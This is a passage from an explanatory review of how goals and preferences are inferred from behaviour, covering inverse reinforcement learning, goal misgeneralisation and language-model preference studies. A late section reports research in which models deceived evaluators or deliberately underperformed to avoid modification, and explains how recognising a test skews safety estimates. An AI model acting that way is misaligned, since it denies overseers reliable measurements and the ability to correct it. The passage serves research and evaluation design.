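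A gap of c bits can still matter, since even 10 bits can mean odds of about 1,000 to 1. Simplicity might then favour the sensible pair over its reverse, but mainly because "find the highest" is slightly shorter than "find the lowest" in the chosen language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably longer than the contrived ones, in which case simplicity would count against it. They give several arguments for this but no proof. Human biases are numerous and specific. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every such effect, which the contrived pairs don't need to do. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may change their mind, so a particular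 sensible pair contains information that isn't in the behaviour. Finally, thousands of years of work on human rationality have produced no simple rule for deriving wishes from behaviour.

The argument from disagreement is weaker than it looks, because the simplest acceptable pair might take far fewer bits to specify than a particular one among thousands. The long failure to find a rule is also weak evidence, since short rules can be hard to find. Even if the conjecture is false, the contrived pairs are still among the shortest, so simplicity doesn't single out the sensible one.

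Other ways of measuring complexity don't solve the problem either. Counting running time as well doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the reward function, or only the planner, still allows at least one contrived pair in which that component is as simple as possible. Requiring the two to be equally complex could still allow a contrived pair that treats the agent as indifferent in some states and perfect in the rest.

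### Naming the mistakes in advance

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and which actions count as mistakes, and can't get these from observation alone. People often agree about when others are being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

One modest assumption is that the agent does better than chance at getting what it wants. This excludes the perfectly bad planner and the indifferent one, but not the perfect planner paired with a tailor-made reward that counts every cigarette as a success. To exclude that pair, the observer also has to restrict the rewards, for example by letting them depend on the smoker's health but not on her actions.

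*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds specific mistakes into its model of the agent. One is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets the agent's impatience. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut gives a utility of 10 immediately, and a vegetarian café three steps beyond the doughnut shop gives 20 one step after arrival. Five steps before the shop, the doughnut is worth 1.7 (10/6) and the café meal 2 (20/10), so the agent heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 10 and the meal only 4 (20/5), so the agent goes in. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a "sophisticated" agent does and may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

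The model also allows false beliefs. It starts with a uniform prior over a range of utilities, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, then updates them jointly on the agent's actions. In one test, the agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer road, and the model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise.

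Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 27 of them (54 per cent) inferred a preference for the café. They present this as agreement with the model, but an evenly divided population would often produce such a result. Their other experiments are more persuasive. When 120 people already had evidence that the agent liked the café, they gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. When people knew less about the agent, they more often suggested that it had false beliefs. For example, the agent on the longer road might have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed.

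An observer who models specific biases can conclude that an agent wants something it seldom chooses. But the observer must include the right bias and decide which utilities count as the agent's preferences. Evans and colleagues choose the undiscounted ones. Someone else could say that the agent at the shop door really does want the doughnut, and no action would contradict them. The agent's beliefs are also unknown, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats the agent's whole model of the world as something that behaviour only partly reveals.

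A known bias can even make behaviour more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards of different sizes lie near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one it is.

An agent may also become less ignorant with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes that the agent is still learning its own rewards and that its total error grows more slowly than the number of steps. If the total grows like the square root of that number, the average error per step after 10,000 steps is about a hundredth of what it was at the start. An observer can then infer a beginner's preferences without being misled by its early mistakes, as long as the beginner doesn't settle on a false belief.

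### Learning the mistakes from many tasks

If nobody can list every human bias, a computer might learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the planner. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, even if the rewards differ. That assumption isn't enough on its own, because a perfect planner and a perfectly bad planner with reversed rewards still fit the person's behaviour equally well in every task. So they tried two additional assumptions.

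The first assumption was that the observer knows the rewards in some tasks. The network learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. The second assumption was that the person plans almost optimally. The network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations with unknown rewards.

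The tasks were random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. The twelve simulated demonstrators included an optimal agent, naive and sophisticated discounters, one that saw only nearby rewards, and others that over- or underestimated the chance of slipping. Each had a noisy and a noiseless version. The score is the share of the maximum true reward that an agent would earn if it planned optimally for the inferred reward.

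| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume that the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume logistic mistakes | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

The last two rows show how much the assumption of near-optimal planning contributes. Without it, the score was 2.6 per cent for every demonstrator, which suggests that the inferred rewards contained almost no information about what each one wanted. Yet in new grids with the same rewards but different walls, this version predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started near optimal. Good predictions therefore don't show that an observer has separated the goal from the planner correctly.

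Learning the planner also introduced error, because a neural network plans only approximately. For each of the five noiseless biased demonstrators, an exact planner that wrongly assumed optimal behaviour scored between 87.5 and 98.9 per cent, higher than the learned planners. But it handled noise badly, and its score fell to 8.7 per cent for two of the noisy demonstrators. Shah and colleagues did not test real people, and they acknowledge that people may use different shortcuts in different kinds of task.

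### When the model of mistakes is slightly wrong

Every model of human error will be wrong in some way, so it matters how much harm a small mistake in the model does. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider an observer who has unlimited data but assumes the wrong model of the agent. They ask whether the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

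An observer who assumes the agent is perfectly optimal has no guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way. An observer who assumes logistic mistakes still finds the best policies if, in every state, the agent takes the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally. But this observer is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if the sole error is a wrong value of β. For the causal entropy model, the ranking is guaranteed only if the sole error is a wrong value of α, the weight on the agent's bonus for acting randomly.

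β also has to be the same in every state. Suppose an agent faces two choices equally often. In the first, the better option leads by 1 and β is 3. In the second, it leads by 2, but the agent is tired and β is 1. An observer who assumes that β is always 1 infers leads of 3 and 2. The observer correctly identifies the better option in both choices, but wrongly concludes that the first matters more. Someone who could help the agent with only one choice would pick the wrong one.

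*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) therefore proposes adjusting β for each comparison people make between a language model's answers, so that biased judgements count for less. This seems better than treating all errors as uniform noise, but a lower positive β only reduces the weight of a biased judgement and can't correct its direction.

A wrong β also does more harm when data are scarce. Suppose coffee is either 1 better than tea or 1 worse, and the shopper takes coffee once. If the observer assumes β = 1, this choice favours the view that coffee is better by about 2.7 to 1. If the observer assumes β = 10, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, so a single slip could convince the observer of the wrong preference. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β was particularly harmful.

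Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the size of the errors. Their distance between two reward functions is 0 if the functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that if behaviour changes smoothly with reward, as in the logistic and causal entropy models, two reward functions almost as far apart as possible can produce arbitrarily similar policies.

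Preferences are hard to infer from near-random behaviour. With β = 1, an agent that prefers coffee by 0.01 takes it 50.25 per cent of the time, and one that prefers tea by 0.01 takes coffee 49.75 per cent of the time. An observer would need about 160,000 choices for the first agent's 0.25-percentage-point deviation from chance to reach twice its standard error. Mistaking which drink the agent prefers might not matter if it hardly cares, but an agent with β = 0.0001 that prefers coffee by 100 behaves exactly like the first. The inference is most fragile for agents that choose badly, which might be the ones that most need help. Requiring the rewards to be large doesn't remove the problem, because potential shaping can add large rewards that cancel out.

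A wrong discount factor causes similar trouble. Suppose the agent's factor is 0.90, it can earn 1 by taking action a or nothing by taking b, and the observer assumes a factor of 0.91. The observer could infer that b earns 910 now and loses 1,000 one step later. At 0.91, b is then worth zero, which fits the agent's behaviour. At the true factor of 0.90, b is worth 10, so anyone planning with the inferred reward would take b. Skalse and Abate prove that the distance can reach at least 0.5 however small the error in the discount factor. The same holds for an error in the probabilities of moving between states.

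These theorems show that a bad inference can fit the data, not that a sensible method would make it. Few methods would choose 910 and −1,000 when 1 and 0 are available. If the observer knew that no reward exceeded 10, the same error in the discount factor could shift the value of b by only 0.1. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

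*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) is more optimistic. It also constructs small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but it identifies conditions under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Under those conditions, improving the model would reliably improve the inference. Skalse and Abate object that one condition requires a single best-fitting reward, which real problems seldom have, and that it is unclear how often another condition holds. They also object to the measure of error, because two reward functions with tiny values can be very close together and still rank everything in opposite orders.

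### Evidence from inside the agent

Two planners may produce the same actions by different calculations. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house that only four tens would beat. Bob is playing as confidently as if he had them. Alice may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and she calls, matching his bet.

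If she calculated her chance of winning from the cards and called because it was above one half, she seems to want the money. If she instead judged her chance from Bob's manner and called because it was below one half, she seems to want Bob. The action is the same in both cases, so no analysis of this single call could distinguish the two pairs, but her calculation does.

This requires the observer to know that a particular quantity inside Alice represents her chance of winning. If Alice is a computer program, a programmer may have labelled that quantity, though the label could be misleading. Brain activity has no such labels, so the observer must work out what it represents from how it relates to the cards, to Bob and to Alice's actions.

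Armstrong and Mindermann accept that, in practice, one would watch Alice in other hands, such as one where she has seen Bob's cards. If she calls when she knows she will lose, she probably wants Bob, provided she understands the rules of poker.

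## Checking an inferred preference in new situations

An observer can test a guess about what Alice wants by watching her play another hand of poker. The observer lists the preferences that fit the behaviour so far, looks for a situation where those preferences would lead to different actions, and then waits for that situation or creates it.

A successful prediction is evidence only against rival goals that predicted something else. Suppose the courier has ended every morning at the depot, next to a bakery, and the depot then moves across town. The observer expects a 95 per cent chance that the courier will drive to the new site if the goal is the depot, and a 5 per cent chance if the goal is the bakery. If the courier drives to the new site, the evidence favours the depot over the bakery by 19 to 1. But the courier may want to see colleagues who moved with the depot. That goal predicts the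 same drive, so the test is no evidence against it.

Failure is harder to interpret. A courier who turns up at the old address, which is now a bakery, may want bread, or may want the depot and not know that it has moved. One who drives around and stops in a suburb is probably lost. The observer can tell the courier the new address and check that the courier can find it when someone pays for the trip. If the courier knows the way and still goes to the bakery, a different goal is the better explanation.

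### The moved coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran this kind of test on neural networks trained to play the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so the player couldn't succeed by memorising a few routes. But the goals "get the coin", "go to the wall" and "go right" all predicted the same behaviour in these levels.

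The researchers then placed the coin at random. The player still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

A player that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers also worked out how often a player that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The trained player missed it less often than that, which might indicate a slight attraction to coins. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, suggests that the 3.63 per cent "overperformance" of its own standard player may simply come from having learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck.

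When the coin was placed randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the player pursued it far more reliably in the test levels, and more randomisation helped further. The effect is surprisingly strong, because a player that ignored the coin would have missed the reward in at most about 2 per cent of the training levels.

The researchers let the player pass through the end wall to test whether it had learned "go right" or "go to the wall", which moving the coin didn't distinguish. The player went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which favours "go right". The critic, a second network that the training method uses to predict rewards, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Anyone who had inferred the player's goal from the critic would have expected the player to stop at the wall.

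Two other games produced similar results. In one, the player learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the maze instead contained a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. In the other, the player earned rewards for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it apparently valued the keys themselves, because it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

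### Wrong goal or lost skill

Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices to distinguish a wrong goal from lost competence. They tested it on paths through a small grid. The table gives each path's surprise in nats under the agent and device hypotheses, where lower is again better.

| Path | Agent | Device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
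| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after the starting point has moved | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal from any start, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The path to the old position looks as goal-directed as a successful one, so its low reward is evidence of a different goal, while the path that gets stuck isn't evidence of any goal. These calculations were feasible because the only goals considered were squares on the grid. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in larger environments, prior probabilities for goals are hard to choose and the computation quickly becomes intractable.

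In later experiments, the amount of variety needed in training depended on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the CoinRun experiment in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the training levels was enough for the player to pursue coins anywhere. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the player kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

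*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions can fail to correct a goal. If the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, a player that always runs right loses at most a thousandth of the average reward, so training for a high average hardly penalises it. Minimax-regret training instead minimises the largest shortfall from the best possible result in any level, and this player falls far short when the coin is out of place. The paper proves that an idealised version of this training prevents the problem. In its experiments, existing versions were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced the wrong goal.

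*CoinRun* reported correct generalisation by a player that kept learning in the test levels without any information about rewards. The result is useful, but the test is easier than the original, in which the player had never seen a displaced coin.

### Having a skill and using it

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tries to measure a language model's competence separately from how far the model uses it towards a goal. Its authors, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, define goal-directedness as

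GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result).

In the simplest of the four tasks, a model is given three to five blocks and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall. Each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent, but the model can measure as often as it likes. Suppose two blocks are 9 and 8.5 cm tall. If the model measured each block once, it would rank them wrongly about one time in three, but measuring each nine times would reduce that to about one in nine.

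The researchers first asked the model only to estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The model's score is its gain in height over random towers divided by the simulated builder's gain. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's 16.8 cm and the model's 16.2 cm, the model scores 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A model that estimates heights badly can still score 1 if it builds as well as its estimates allow.

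The other tasks were to divide blocks of known heights into two nearly equal towers, to build such towers despite random disturbances and distractions, and to do all of this without being told the heights. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Several scored 1 when they only had to divide the blocks, but most scored below 1 on the tasks that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, and their shortfall was within the margin of uncertainty.

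Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in a single conversation, so longer conversations did not fully explain the decline. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well below what its measured skills allowed.

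The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model. But all four tasks involve stacking blocks, so the evidence is limited. The score is also accurate only if a model makes full use of its skills in the small tasks. A model that held back equally in the small tasks and the full task would still score 1. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short, so a model that stops measuring blocks early may be successfully pursuing brevity, even though it looks like a weak effort to build a tall tower.

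### Rankings from forced choices

The block tasks give the model a goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what models prefer without one. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and usually repeated each prompt ten times.

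They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, and those choices were also less likely to form cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Three outcomes make three pairs, and two of the eight possible sets of choices form a cycle, so random choices would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models and four kinds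 of outcome. Their fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

A single ranking predicted the held-out answers impressively well, but those questions had the same form as the ones used for fitting. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models gave the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, so the rankings also predict some answers outside the forced-choice format.

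The most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. This figure comes from fitting a curve of the form a ln N + b to the utilities of saving N lives in each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference in b. When the curves are flat, meaning a is small, a small difference in utility can produce a large exchange rate. For example, if d is 1.15, the rate is about ten to one when a is 0.5 and about a hundred to one when a is 0.25.

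### Wording, order and context

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared the same countries using rating scales. A hierarchy of countries appeared again on a four-point scale that forced the model to favour some lives over others, but the scores were more uniform on a five-point scale with a neutral option. The paper concludes that such answers result largely from the question format. A weak preference could produce the same pattern if the model expressed it only when it had to choose. The ranking alone would then badly exaggerate how strong that preference is.

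The order of the options matters too. When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that always answering "A" indicates indifference, and they report that averaging over both orders makes the fitted utilities more accurate.

The changes in the amount show that GPT-4o wasn't simply choosing "A" every time, but a bias towards "A" could also hide a weak preference. Suppose the model would choose x over y 62 per cent of the time without any bias, and its bias towards the first option is 2 on the logistic scale. It then chooses x 92 per cent of the time when x comes first and 18 per cent when it comes second. The average is 55 per cent, which makes the preference look weaker than it is. Estimating the bias separately, as some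 later studies do, avoids this error.

Mazeika and colleagues also varied the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels for two models, and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities remained highly correlated, which is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable. But a correlation across hundreds of outcomes may come largely from obvious differences, such as between a kayak and an asteroid impact, so choices between similar outcomes could still change.

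A model may have a preference even if its answers change with the wording of the question. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that the order and wording of moral questions change people's answers too. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) tested a more substantial change by naming the values behind two possible actions. Larger models generally kept to their original decisions more often than smaller ones.

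Contradictions may also have a structure. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats them as evidence that a model has several rankings. Suppose a model uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each a third of the time. It will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The three rankings explain this cycle exactly, but anyone fitting a single ranking would have to treat it as noise. The extra rankings must also predict new choices, because adding rankings makes the old choices easier to fit even if the model doesn't have those rankings.

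Even a very good fit to a choice formula may mean little. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model must answer with a single token, which is a word or part of a word, its method of selecting the token is mathematically the same as the logistic model of choice. A setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. A model that chooses A 80 per cent of the time at temperature 1 would choose it 94 per cent of the time at 0.5, with no change to its internal scores. The paper leaves open whether the investment preferences it measured would persist if the model reasoned at length first.

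### Preferences that a model acts on

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those they reveal by acting. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they state with the choices they make in detailed scenarios. But like stated principles, choices about imaginary situations, such as a runaway trolley, have no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose.

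In one of their experiments, the researchers let models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. A model that chooses the shorter list to alphabetise might dislike tedious work, or might just prefer short answers. They therefore compared tedious tasks with creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, at the same output length. Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and the difference was larger in more capable models.

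In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not welcome. The estimated effect was −310 Elo points, which means a model would choose such a question only about 14 per cent of the time over an otherwise similar one at the scale's reference level.

Models also strongly preferred questions designed to elicit what they write when given complete freedom. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for leisure. However, a language model helped to write those questions, while people wrote the others, and models also preferred well-written questions. Rewriting the human questions to the same standard would help to show whether the models were choosing leisure or polished prose. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) acknowledges a similar ambiguity in experiments that set coins against content,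 because models may simply have chosen whichever action paid more.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a preferred outcome makes a model work harder. They told models that if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. For each model, they compared outcomes from the top and bottom thirds of its own ranking. A panel of three other models then judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

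| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without an appeal to make an effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. An appeal for effort improved the texts, so the models could have written better ones, and the judges could detect the difference. The rankings that predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices therefore did not usefully predict effort.

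This doesn't make the rankings meaningless, because a model might try equally hard whatever the sponsor funds, or might not believe the sponsor exists. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks. A preference can evidently predict one kind of behaviour but not another, so researchers need to test it on the kind they care about.

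### When a model recognises the test

Drivers often slow down for speed cameras, so even accurate camera readings are not a reliable guide to how fast they drive elsewhere. A language model's behaviour can likewise depend on signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or a demand to answer "A" or "B". *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites research in which models deceived evaluators or deliberately underperformed, arguably to avoid modification or oversight.

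Suppose a model chooses the safe option 99 per cent of the time when it classifies a situation as a test and 70 per cent otherwise. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, it will choose safely in about 96 per cent of them. If it mistakes 5 per cent of ordinary situations for tests, it will choose safely in only about 71 per cent of ordinary situations. The rates differ because the input distribution has changed, while the model's policy has stayed the same. More tests of the same kind would only make the 96 per cent estimate more precise.

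The two mice behaved identically while the cheese stayed on the left, so the observer had to move it to tell them apart. Similarly, to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the observer can present the same choice in an obvious test and in a realistic task. If the behaviour differs, the setting matters, though the cause might be the extra detail in the realistic version rather than recognition of the test. Finding no difference is reassuring only if the model took the realistic version for ordinary use.

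### What to report

A report of an inferred preference should let readers see which predictions the preference supports. The table gives the information they need for the CoinRun player and for Zhou and Ackerman's rankings of lives saved in different countries.

| What to state | CoinRun player | Country rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Reaching the coin, the wall or the area beyond it | Numbers of lives saved, by nationality |
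| Baseline | A player that can't see the coin | Guessing, which is right half the time |
| Class of orderings | "Coin", "wall" or "right" | One ranking for each model |
| Situations | Generated levels with a moved coin or a permeable wall | Choices between two written outcomes |
| Rationality model | None fitted, but deaths and getting stuck counted separately | Utilities with normally distributed noise |
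| Accuracy on new cases | "Right" correct at the wall 114 times out of 114 | 93.4% of held-out choices |

The rationality model is easy to leave out, but it can change the conclusion. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines logistic mistakes with lapses, in which the language model picks at random. Suppose a language model chooses x over y 90 per cent of the time. It might have a moderate preference and make logistic mistakes, or have an overwhelming preference and lapse on a fifth of its choices. Doubling the difference in value between the options would distinguish these explanations. The rate would rise to 98.8 per cent if the mistakes were logistic, but stay at 90 if they were lapses.

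Researchers should also report what was new about the held-out cases. These might be new pairs of familiar outcomes, outcomes the model had never ranked, or a different kind of behaviour. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) warns that a model that passes a consistency audit has passed it only for the items and prompts in the audit. Difficulty also matters, because a choice between a kayak and an asteroid impact is much easier to predict than one between a kayak and a canoe.
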